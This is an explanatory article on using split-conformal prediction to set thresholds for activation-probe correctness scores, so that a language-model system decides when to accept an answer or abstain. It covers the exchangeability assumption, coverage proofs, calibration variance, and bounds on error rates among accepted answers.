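# Conformal prediction for activation-probe correctness scores and the exchangeability assumption

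## Probe scores and the decision to accept or abstain

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a predictive model's output into a decision with a proved error bound. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal state and scores whether a statement is true or an answer correct. Researchers combine the two to decide when to rely on a language model's answer. The system accepts the answer if the probe's score clears a threshold and otherwise abstains, which can mean replying "I don't know", looking the matter up or handing the question to a stronger model. The conformal method sets the threshold using questions whose answers people have already marked right or wrong. The error bound depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which roughly means that the new questions come from the same source as the marked ones, in no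 special order. Users' questions may not meet this assumption, and much of the research concerns what happens when they don't.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called the token's activation (or hidden state), which the next layer takes as input. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

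A linear probe uses the activation from one layer at one token. Researchers usually take the last token of the question or answer, because by then the model has processed everything before it. In the standard form, which Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, use as a baseline, the probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through the sigmoid function:

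p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, and p is the score, which the sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1. (Mrykhin and Malykh score the chance that an answer is wrong, so the correctness score is 1 − p.) To train the probe, a researcher collects examples with known labels, 1 or 0, and runs logistic regression, which finds weights that give high scores to examples labeled 1 and low scores to those labeled 0. Training the probe does not change the language model.

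A mean-difference probe is simpler still. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged the activations of questions that a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and took the line from the second average to the first as their direction w. The score is then

s(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. This is a signed distance. It measures how far along the line an activation lies, with positive numbers on the "correct" side. Such probes need little data: 2,560 trivia questions did as well as the full set of 48,540. The best layer varies from model to model, and researchers find it by trying many. It tends to lie somewhere between the middle of the stack and the end.

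The approach goes back to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who trained a neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations (described in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*).

### Truth labels and correctness labels

A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true, and its labels come from facts about the world. For instance, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built statements about cities from a geographical database. "The city of Mâcon is located in France" has the label true for every language model, including one whose training data never mentioned Mâcon.

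To label data for a correctness probe, the researcher puts a question to the model, records the activation, lets the model answer and marks the answer against a key. The same question can therefore be labelled 1 for one model and 0 for another. Marking is usually automatic and somewhat crude. For example, Mrykhin and Malykh count a trivia answer as right if it contains the reference answer. A model can also answer the same question differently on different tries, so Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, sampled ten answers to each question and trained on the share that were wrong. When the probe had to score a question before the model answered it, this target did at least as well as a single right-or-wrong mark for every model and dataset they tried.

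A probe trained on correctness labels could be tracking the model's own judgement of its answers instead of their correctness. It could still perform well, because a model asked to check its answers usually accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated correctness from self-judgement by collecting wrong answers that the model endorsed and right answers that it rejected. Lu fitted mean-difference probes on correctness labels alone, in either mathematics or film trivia, and tested each on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. Because Lu deliberately collected these conflicts, the result does not show how common they are, but it suggests that wrong answers the model endorses will get past an acceptance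 threshold. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) similarly reports that its probe does not catch wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

### One question from prompt to decision

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' test questions include "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" The model processes the prompt, and before it generates any of its answer, the researcher saves the activation at the question's last token, from the layer chosen earlier. The probe subtracts μ, projects the result onto w and returns a single number, the score. Suppose the score is 2.2 and the threshold is 1.5. The system accepts, the model writes "the United Kingdom", and the user sees that answer. If the score had been 0.7, the system would have abstained.

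Scoring before the model answers avoids generating answers that the system would discard, but the scores are somewhat less accurate. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Miftakhova and Zaytsev's best detectors lost an average of 6.6% in ranking quality when they used only the question.

### How well probes separate right answers from wrong ones

Researchers mostly measure a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

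Some published AUROCs are very high. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested three models of about seven billion parameters on three datasets and got a mean AUROC of 0.952 from a plain logistic probe on the best single layer. The mean-difference direction alone reached 0.834, and removing it from the activations reduced detection to 0.499. But in these tests the models only read pairs of right and wrong answers supplied by the datasets. In a pilot with 817 examples, Lee and colleagues applied the direction learned from such pairs to answers that a model had generated itself, and the AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. They did not retrain the direction for the pilot, so the model's own errors may still produce a different signal in its activations.

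Ready-made answers bring a further difficulty, because the wrong ones may simply be worded differently. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, computed a score from the wording of the answers alone, with no access to any model's activations, and it reached 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark for detecting made-up answers. One of their probes scored 0.96 there and dropped to 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses. (Lee and colleagues did rule out answer length as the explanation for their results, but length is only one of the ways in which two texts can differ.)

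On HaluBench, which has no answer key in the prompt, two supervised probes averaged 0.88 across twelve models. On RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents, the same probes performed at chance, scoring 0.47 and 0.46 on the main model. The 0.88 needs some caution because Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their wording-only score as uninformative on freely generated answers, but report 0.77 for it on HaluBench.

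Scores are lower for short answers that the model produced itself, which are closer to what a working system would face. Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probes, trained and tested on the same kind of question, scored between 0.51 and 0.82 across nine combinations of model and dataset, and about 0.76 on trivia. At 0.76, a probe ranks a wrong answer above a right one in roughly one comparison in four. Changing the threshold doesn't change that ranking, so a threshold that accepts most right answers will also accept many wrong ones, and a strict limit on errors will mean abstaining often.

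### Why a score of 0.9 does not mean 90% correct

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can rank answers well even when its scores are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is correct. If the scores are calibrated, about 90% of the answers that receive 0.9 are correct.

The Hungerford score of 2.2 was a distance. The sigmoid converts it to 0.90, which looks like a probability but depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation at that layer were twice as large, the distance would be 4.4 and the converted score 0.99. If they were half as large, the distance would be 1.1 and the score 0.75. The model's answers and the ranking of the questions would be the same in all three cases. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make this objection to mean-difference probes and to support-vector machines, another kind of classifier that outputs a distance from a dividing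 boundary. They argue that forcing the distance into the range from 0 to 1 does not calibrate it, and that a score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain or just that the probe is weak.

Logistic regression is trained to output probabilities, but these can still be badly off, probably because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples almost perfectly and so become overconfident. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on 400 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They grouped new examples by score and measured the average gap between the scores in each group and the share of its answers that were right. On examples written in the same style as the training set, the gap was 0.231. For one statistics question, the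 probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling, which fits a new sigmoid to the scores using labelled examples, cut the average gap to 0.086.

Other probes are better calibrated before any correction. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Platt scaling improved a linear probe's Brier score only from 0.198 to 0.184. (The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.) *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a probe that was far better calibrated on factual questions than the model's stated confidence, although the probe's scale did not carry over to mathematics problems. A score of 0.9 may therefore be close to the true probability for one probe and far off for another, and a developer can find out which only by checking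 against marked answers. Split-conformal methods, the simplest kind, instead use marked answers to set a threshold. They leave the scale as it is and treat the scores as a ranking.

### Three sets of questions, and exchangeability

This calls for three separate sets of labelled questions. The developer fits the probe's weights on the training set, uses the calibration set only to set the threshold, and measures the finished system's performance on the test set. A threshold chosen on the training questions would be too optimistic, because the probe was fitted to their labels and separates correct from incorrect answers better on them than it will on new questions. Questions used to choose the layer would cause the same problem. Mrykhin and Malykh used 10,000 trivia questions for training, another 1,000 for choices such as the layer, and 17,944 for testing. A conformal threshold would need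 a separate calibration set.

The proof of the error bound requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n,

(Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Zσ(1), …, Zσ(n)).

Each Z is one example, made up of a question's activation and its label. Informally, all orderings of the same examples are equally likely.

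Suppose a model answers seven of ten questions correctly. Someone writes the questions on cards, shuffles them and deals two. The chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is 7/10 × 3/9, or 7/30, and the chance of a wrong one followed by a right one is 3/10 × 7/9, also 7/30. The two cards are exchangeable because their order doesn't affect the probability. They are not independent, because if the first is right, the chance that the second is right falls from 7/10 to 6/9.

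Statisticians more often assume that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), as they would be if the dealer put the first card back and reshuffled before dealing the second. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be i.i.d., as the cards dealt without replacement show. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives another example, in which one coin lands heads 90% of the time, another lands heads 10% of the time, and someone picks one at random and tosses it twice. The tosses are exchangeable because heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.09. They are not independent, because the first toss indicates which coin was probably picked, and so the two tosses match 82% of the time.

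Exchangeability requires more than identical distributions. If a calibration set is one randomly drawn question copied a hundred times, and the test question is a fresh draw from the same pool, each item has the same distribution. But the items are not exchangeable, because the test question is almost always the one that differs from the rest, and reordering the items would move it to another position.

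Most experiments randomly split one pool of labelled questions into a calibration set and a test set, which makes the questions exchangeable by construction. Users' questions don't come from that pool. If the calibration questions are trivia and users want help with mathematics, swapping a calibration question with a user's question changes the joint distribution, so the proof of the conformal guarantee no longer applies.

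## What the split-conformal theorem proves about a probe score

Split-conformal prediction turns a probe's score into a set of labels. With the labels "correct" and "incorrect", the set can contain either one, both or neither. If the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, the probability that the set contains the true label, called the coverage, is at least 1 − α. The developer chooses α in advance. With α = 0.1, the set misses the true label at most 10% of the time.

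Vovk, Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. In the original version, now called full conformal prediction, the developer retrains the classifier for every new question, once with each possible label. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, according to Angelopoulos and colleagues. It trains the classifier only once, but *Hedging predictions in machine learning* points out that its predictions can be less informative, because no labelled example is used for both training and calibration.

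### From a score to a set of labels

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the probe, then freeze it.
2. For each of the n calibration questions, compute the nonconformity score of the true label, a number that is larger when the label fits the probe's output badly.
3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q̂.
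4. For a new question, compute the nonconformity score of "correct" and of "incorrect", and keep each label whose score is no larger than q̂.

For probes that output a signed distance s, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the nonconformity score

exp(−y · s)

where y is 1 for "correct" (or "true") and −1 for "incorrect" (or "false"). A large positive s makes the score of "correct" small and the score of "incorrect" large. If the probe outputs a probability, the usual choice is one minus the probability of the label.

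Suppose there are 500 calibration questions and α = 0.1. Then (n + 1)(1 − α) = 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to k = 451. Suppose the 451st smallest nonconformity score is 4.48, which is exp(1.5). The Hungerford question has a probe score of 2.2, so its nonconformity score is 0.11 for "correct" and 9.03 for "incorrect". Only the score for "correct" is below 4.48, so the set is {correct}. If the probe score were 0.7, the nonconformity scores would be 0.50 and 2.01, and the set would contain both labels.

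The system accepts an answer only when the set is exactly {correct}:

| Probe score s | Prediction set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| above 1.5 | {correct} | accept |
| from −1.5 to 1.5 | {correct, incorrect} | abstain |
| below −1.5 | {incorrect} | abstain |

The threshold of 1.5 is thus the logarithm of q̂. If q̂ were below 1, the middle row would contain an empty set instead of both labels. With 500 calibration questions, q̂ is below 1 when at least 451 of them fall on the correct side of zero, so empty sets appear only if the probe is about 90% accurate or better with a cutoff of zero.

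The scale of the activations doesn't affect these decisions, because doubling every activation would also move the threshold from 1.5 to 3. Applying the sigmoid doesn't affect them either. If p = σ(s), one minus the probability of a label increases whenever exp(−y · s) does, so the two formulas rank the examples the same way and give the same prediction sets.

### Why the set contains the true label

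Let S₁, …, S₅₀₀ be the nonconformity scores of the calibration examples, each computed with its true label. Let S₅₀₁ be the nonconformity score of the new question with its own true label. Nobody knows this last number when the system makes its decision, but the proof only needs it to exist. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal. The argument, in the form that Angelopoulos and colleagues give it, then runs as follows:

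1. By construction, the set contains the true label exactly when S₅₀₁ ≤ q̂, the 451st smallest calibration score.
2. This happens exactly when S₅₀₁ is among the 451 smallest of all 501 scores. If it is below q̂, at most 450 calibration scores are smaller than it, so its rank is 451 or less. If it is above q̂, at least 451 are smaller, so its rank is 452 or more.
3. **Because the examples are exchangeable, S₅₀₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501.**
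4. The probability of a rank of 451 or less is therefore 451/501, or 90.02%.

Only step 3 uses exchangeability. The other steps are counting and hold for any 501 numbers. In general, the coverage is k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α, because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), and it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise coverage, since the procedure keeps a label whose score equals q̂.

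The proof also shows why the formula for k uses n + 1. A developer who took the 90th percentile of the calibration scores would use rank 450, and the coverage would be 450/501, or 89.8%, slightly below the target. The correction matters more in small samples. With eight calibration questions, the formula gives k = 9, but there are only eight scores. By convention q̂ is then infinite, so every set contains both labels and the system always abstains. A target of 90% needs at least nine calibration questions, and a target of 99% needs at least 99.

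The argument does not depend on the language model, the layer, the number of weights in the probe or the shape of the score distribution. It holds for any sample size and even if the probe predicts correctness poorly.

### Where the probe's training data can come from

Step 3 requires the 501 scores to be exchangeable. They are if the 501 examples are exchangeable and the same fixed function scores each one. The developer therefore freezes the probe and keeps the calibration questions out of its training.

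The training questions can come from any source. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable given the training data, and the simplest way to meet this condition is to use a training set that is independent of both. A developer could train a probe on film trivia, calibrate it on medical exam questions, and have valid coverage for further exam questions from the same source. If the probe's direction transfers poorly to medicine, more of the true labels in the calibration set will have high nonconformity scores, q̂ will rise, and the system will usually abstain more.

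The calibration questions must match the test questions in every other respect, including the language model, the prompt format and how the model generates answers, since changing any of these can alter the activations or the labels. The developer must also make all choices about the probe without looking at the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of someone who fits two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration data. Coverage can then fall below the target even though the data are exchangeable, because the choice depended on the calibration examples but not on the test example.

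### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

The 90.02% is an average over calibration sets as well as test questions, but a developer has only one calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually easy questions, q̂ will be too low and every later user will get less than 90% coverage.

When the questions are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, the coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. With 500 questions and α = 0.1 it is

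coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k) = Beta(451, 50)

which has a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all calibration sets of this size therefore give coverage between 87% and 93%, and a little under half give less than 90%. The spread shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's calibration sets contain between 1,327 and 1,628 statements, and at that size the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. (Their true spread may be larger, because they keep each statement and its negation in the same set, and such pairs are not independent.)

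Exchangeability alone does not guarantee coverage near 90% for a particular calibration set. Suppose someone shuffles 501 question cards and deals 500 of them into the calibration set. The prediction set for the remaining card either contains the true label or doesn't, so coverage for that calibration set is either 100% or 0%. Over many shuffles, the prediction set contains the true label 90% of the time, as the theorem requires.

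A developer who wants more assurance can use a stricter threshold. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to choose one so that coverage is at least 1 − α for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets. In the simple version, the developer subtracts √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) from α before running the procedure. For 500 questions and δ = 0.05, this means running it at α = 0.045 and taking the score at rank 479. Vovk's sharper version uses exact binomial probabilities and requires only rank 462. The developer can then be 95% sure that coverage is at least 90%, but abstentions become somewhat more frequent.

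### Coverage for a topic or a single question

Even with a typical calibration set, 90% coverage is an average over questions, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Coverage within a group or for a particular input is called conditional coverage. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. A probe system could likewise cover 98% of geography questions and 75% of medical questions, and still meet its target if users ask about geography often enough.

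Gaps of this size do occur with language models. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) took several answers to each question from Llama-3-8B and kept those whose scores passed a single conformal threshold. The scores came from a separate verifier instead of a probe, and a question counted as covered if at least one of the kept answers was right. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the target was 70% and average coverage was 69.5%, but coverage in the worse of two groups of questions was 49.3%. On grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the target was 95% and average coverage was 95.1%, but coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups was 79.9%. That last figure varied a good deal between random splits of the data.

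One remedy is to choose groups beforehand, for example by topic, and compute a separate q̂ from the calibration questions in each. The proof then applies within every group, but each threshold depends on fewer questions, so coverage varies more. If 500 questions divide evenly into ten topics, each threshold depends on 50 questions, and the standard deviation of coverage rises from 1.3 to about 4 percentage points. When α = 0.1, a topic with fewer than nine calibration questions gets no accepted answers.

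The groups can also be the labels, with one threshold for right answers and another for wrong ones. The set then contains "incorrect" for at least 90% of wrong answers, so the system accepts at most 10% of them.

The threshold can also vary smoothly with some measure of difficulty. Ye and colleagues did this with a conformal version of quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile from a question's features. Their more conservative variant raised coverage in the worst group to 69.2% on TriviaQA and 88.8% on GSM8K. But a learned threshold with no conformal correction reached 68.7% and 88.5%, so most of the improvement on these datasets came from taking difficulty into account. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves that quantile regression on held-out data is minimax optimal for approximate coverage across groups, which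 roughly means that no other method has a better worst case.

Ideally the target would hold for each question separately. Vovk proved that no useful method can achieve this for every possible data distribution when the inputs vary continuously, as activations effectively do. At almost every activation, such a method would have to include each label with probability at least 1 − α. The system accepts an answer only if the set leaves out "incorrect", so at α = 0.1 it would accept the answer to almost any question with probability at most 10%, even if the probe separated right and wrong answers perfectly.

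Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of this result by imagining a small change to the data. They take any activation and suppose that one question in a billion produces exactly that activation and that the model always answers it wrongly. A method that works for every distribution must work for this one, so it must usually include "incorrect" at that activation. But a calibration set of 500 questions would almost certainly look the same whether or not these rare questions existed, so the method must include "incorrect" almost as often when they don't exist.

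The impossibility result applies to methods that assume nothing about the data. A developer who assumes, for example, that answers with similar activations are similarly likely to be correct may be able to do better, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

### Valid coverage from a useless probe

A set that contains both labels always contains the true one, so a probe can reach the coverage target without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the scores are pure noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.28. About 80% of new questions score between −1.28 and 1.28 and get both labels. Another 10% score higher and get {correct}, and the remaining 10% score lower and get {incorrect}.

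Coverage is 90% whatever the model's accuracy, because a wrong answer is as likely to get the set {correct} as a right answer is to get the set {incorrect}. The system abstains on nine questions in ten. The answers it accepts have the same error rate as the model's answers overall, so half of them are wrong if the model is wrong half the time.

If the language model is accurate enough, a useless probe may never abstain. Suppose the model answers 95% of questions correctly and the probe gives every question a score of 1. Among 500 calibration questions, about 475 have right answers and share the lower nonconformity score, so the 451st smallest score almost certainly comes from one of them. The set for every new question is then {correct}. Coverage is 95%, which is above the target, even though the system accepts every wrong answer.

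Readers can learn little about a probe from coverage without also seeing the acceptance rate and the errors among accepted answers. A better probe accepts more correct answers at the same α.

### Why the result is not a degree of belief

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad apply the threshold in an equivalent form. For each label they compute a conformal p-value,

p = (1 + the number of calibration examples with a nonconformity score at least as high) / (n + 1)

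and keep the label if p is greater than α. A p-value looks like a probability that the label is right, but it measures something else. Suppose 20 of the 500 calibration examples have nonconformity scores at least as high as the 9.03 that the Hungerford question gets for "incorrect". The p-value is 21/501, or 0.042, and the set leaves the label out. This means that few examples fit their true labels so badly. It does not mean that the answer has a 4.2% chance of being wrong. To estimate that chance, the developer would have to look at questions with scores near 2.2 and count how many the model got wrong, and the p-value doesn't involve such a count. The p-values of the two labels need not even add up to 1. If 380 calibration examples had nonconformity scores at least as high as the one for "correct", that label's p-value would be 0.76.

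The size of the prediction set also does not reliably indicate whether the language model knows anything about the subject, and a set with a single label is not evidence that it does. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They calibrated a mean-difference probe on true and false statements about real cities. The probe separated these well enough to leave a gap near the middle of the scale where the prediction set was empty, and the researchers expected the invented statements to fall into the gap. With activations from Llama-3-8B, most of them fell outside it, and the probe labelled them true or false. The theorem does not cover kinds of statements that were missing from the calibration set, so this result does not contradict it.

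### The chance that an answer is accepted and wrong

Users of an accept-or-abstain system mostly care about the wrong answers that get through. When the system accepts a wrong answer, the set is {correct} and the true label is "incorrect", so the set has missed the true label. Accepted wrong answers are therefore a subset of the misses:

P(accepted and wrong) ≤ P(the set misses the true label) ≤ α

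With α = 0.1, at most 10% of all questions lead to an accepted wrong answer, on average over calibration sets. This is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. The accepted error rate is a share of accepted answers only, so the bound on it is larger:

accepted error rate = P(accepted and wrong) / P(accepted) ≤ α / acceptance rate

If the system accepts 40% of questions, the bound on the error rate among accepted answers is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Out of 1,000 questions it accepts 400, and up to 100 of those answers could be wrong under the theorem. At an acceptance rate of 10%, the bound reaches 100%, so any error rate is possible. If an unlucky calibration set puts coverage two standard deviations below average, at 87.3%, the error rate at 40% acceptance could be as high as 32%.

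The actual rate may be much lower, because a set can also miss by giving {incorrect} to a right answer. In the example with 500 calibration questions, 49 have nonconformity scores above q̂. Each of these is either a wrong answer that scored above 1.5, which the system would accept, or a right answer that scored below −1.5. If 200 of the 500 questions scored above 1.5 and 15 of the 49 were wrong answers, the error rate among accepted calibration answers would be 7.5%. If all 49 were wrong answers, it would be 24.5%. The theorem limits the total number of misses but not how they divide between the two kinds. The developer can count each kind, but the count gives only an estimate from the same data that set the threshold, not a bound covered by the proof.

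Choosing a smaller α does not necessarily lower the bound on the error rate among accepted answers. To get a bound of 10% while accepting 40% of answers, the developer would need α = 0.04. But in this example a smaller α raises the threshold above 1.5, so the system accepts fewer answers. If the acceptance rate fell to 16% at α = 0.04, the bound would still be 25%. A developer who needs to limit the error rate among accepted answers has to choose the threshold with a method that bounds that rate directly.

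## What can be proved about errors among accepted answers

Suppose a developer has 600 calibration questions, of which the model answered 401 correctly and 199 incorrectly. At one threshold the system would accept 300 of these answers, including 18 wrong ones. The 18 are 6% of the accepted answers (the accepted error rate), 9% of the wrong answers (the wrong-answer acceptance rate) and 3% of all the questions. Researchers have proved bounds on all three rates, but one rate can be low while another is high. Some of the bounds hold only on average over calibration sets, while others hold "with high probability", meaning for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets.

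### Limiting the share of wrong answers that get through

To limit the wrong-answer acceptance rate, the developer applies the split-conformal procedure to the wrong answers alone. With the 199 wrong answers and α = 0.05, the rank is ⌈200 × 0.95⌉ = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest probe score among them. The system accepts a new answer only if it scores higher than the threshold. By the same rank argument as for coverage, a new wrong answer that is exchangeable with the 199 has at most a 10/200, or 5%, chance of being accepted.

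This is also a hypothesis test. The hypothesis is "this answer is wrong", and the system accepts the answer only if its score is strong evidence against that. The conformal p-value, computed here from wrong answers only, measures the evidence:

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with a score at least as high) / (199 + 1)

If four wrong calibration answers score at least as high as the new answer, p is 5/200, or 0.025, and the system accepts the new answer. A wrong answer gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The p-value is not the chance that the new answer is wrong.

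The threshold depends only on the wrong answers in the calibration set, so the proof requires exchangeability only among wrong answers. The bound would still hold if users asked much harder questions than the calibration set contains, as long as the wrong answers to those questions were exchangeable with the wrong calibration answers.

*FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) bounds this rate for language models, treating the acceptance of a made-up answer as the error to control. Its threshold is also a ranked score from the wrong answers, but the bound holds with high probability, not just on average. With the average version, 199 wrong answers and rank 190, about 46% of calibration sets lead to a wrong-answer acceptance rate above 5%. To be 95% sure of staying below 5%, the developer has to use the score at rank 195, which only four of the wrong calibration answers exceed.

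The error rate among accepted answers can still be high, because it also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the system accepts 5% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. Then 4.8% of accepted answers are wrong if the model is wrong on a third of questions, and 29% are wrong if it is wrong on 80% of questions.

Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) prove in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* that their system accepts, on average, at least a share 1 − α of right answers. The theorem uses only the calibration questions that the model answered correctly, so it does not bound the error rate among accepted answers, although they say in their abstract that their method does. A score unrelated to correctness would satisfy the theorem while accepting about the same share of wrong answers as of right ones. In their experiments, the error rate among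 accepted answers did stay below α.

### Testing the accepted error rate at one threshold

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error rate among accepted answers by testing candidate thresholds one at a time. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that more than a share α of the accepted answers are wrong. The developer certifies the threshold only if the calibration data give strong evidence against that hypothesis.

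The threshold that accepts 300 calibration answers, 18 of them wrong, can be tested against a target of 10%. If the true error rate among accepted answers were exactly 10%, the number of wrong answers among the 300 would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 30. The chance of 18 or fewer would be 0.0097, and smaller still if the true rate were higher. Because this is below δ = 0.05, the developer can certify the threshold. If the true rate is above 10%, the developer will certify the threshold for at most 5% of calibration sets.

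The same calculation gives an upper confidence bound, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the largest error rate at which 18 or fewer wrong answers would still have a 5% chance:

upper bound = the 95th percentile of Beta(18 + 1, 300 − 18) = 8.8%

The developer observed an error rate of 6% among accepted answers but can certify only that the true rate is at most 8.8%. The gap is there because the calibration set may, by chance, contain unusually few high-scoring wrong answers. It shrinks as the set grows. With 180 wrong answers among 3,000 accepted, the observed rate is still 6%, but the certified bound is 6.8%.

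The calculation is valid only if the calibration questions are independent draws from one distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough, for the same reason that it does not guarantee coverage for a particular calibration set.

### Correcting for the choice among many thresholds

A developer usually wants to try many thresholds and use the lowest one that passes. If each of 20 bad thresholds has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each p-value must be at most 0.0025. The threshold with 18 errors has a p-value of 0.0097, so it no longer passes.

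The table gives the certified bound for 18 wrong answers among 300, with an overall δ of 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler alternative to the exact binomial calculation.

| Calculation | One threshold, fixed in advance | 20 thresholds, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 13.1% | 16.0% |

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The developer fixes an order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each threshold at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Because each test uses the full δ, the threshold with 18 errors would pass if every stricter one had passed.

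However, the sequence cannot start at too high a threshold, because a threshold that accepts too few calibration answers cannot pass. At a target error rate of 10% and δ = 0.05, it must accept at least 29, even if all of them are right. In an image-classification experiment with 1,001 candidate thresholds, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues left out those that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. Bonferroni would have required a p-value of about 0.0001 or lower for each test in that experiment. Across their experiments, fixed-sequence testing certified considerably more useful thresholds than Bonferroni did.

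Two methods published in 2026 use these tests for language models, and both aim to bound the accepted error rate with high probability. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove their bound for a fixed list of K thresholds, each tested at δ/K. They state it for exchangeable data, but the proof uses independence. The theorem doesn't cover their printed algorithm, which tests every score in the calibration set as a threshold at the full δ and keeps the loosest one that passes. With a target of 10%, the threshold with 18 errors passes in the algorithm but fails when tested at δ/20, as the theorem requires for 20 thresholds.

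Wang, Duan and colleagues also skip the correction in *COIN*, on the grounds that the error rate typically rises as the threshold loosens. They accept a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. This is fixed-sequence testing if the list of thresholds is fixed in advance, and it is valid whether or not the error rate rises steadily. But if the list included every possible threshold, none would pass, because a threshold that accepts only one answer has an upper bound of 95% on its error rate even when that answer is right. The list therefore has to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers.

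### Conformal risk control and conformal abstention

Conformal risk control extends the split-conformal argument from coverage to other kinds of error. The developer defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each question and wants its expected value on a new question to be at most α. For abstention, the loss can be 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The rule is then to use the lowest threshold at which

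(number of accepted wrong calibration answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 counts the new question's answer as if it were wrong and accepted. With 600 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the threshold can accept at most 29 wrong answers, since (29 + 1)/601 is just under 5%.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a proof that compares this rule with an imaginary one:

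1. Imagine choosing the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 601 questions, including the new one, is at most α. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new question at this threshold is also at most α.
2. The actual rule assumes the worst about the new question, so its threshold is at least as high as the imaginary one.
3. Raising the threshold can turn an acceptance into an abstention but never the reverse, so the loss on the new question cannot increase. Its expected value under the actual rule is therefore at most α too.

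Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply this rule to language models. They bound what they call the hallucination rate, which is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. To bound the error rate among accepted answers, a developer again has to divide this bound by the acceptance rate.

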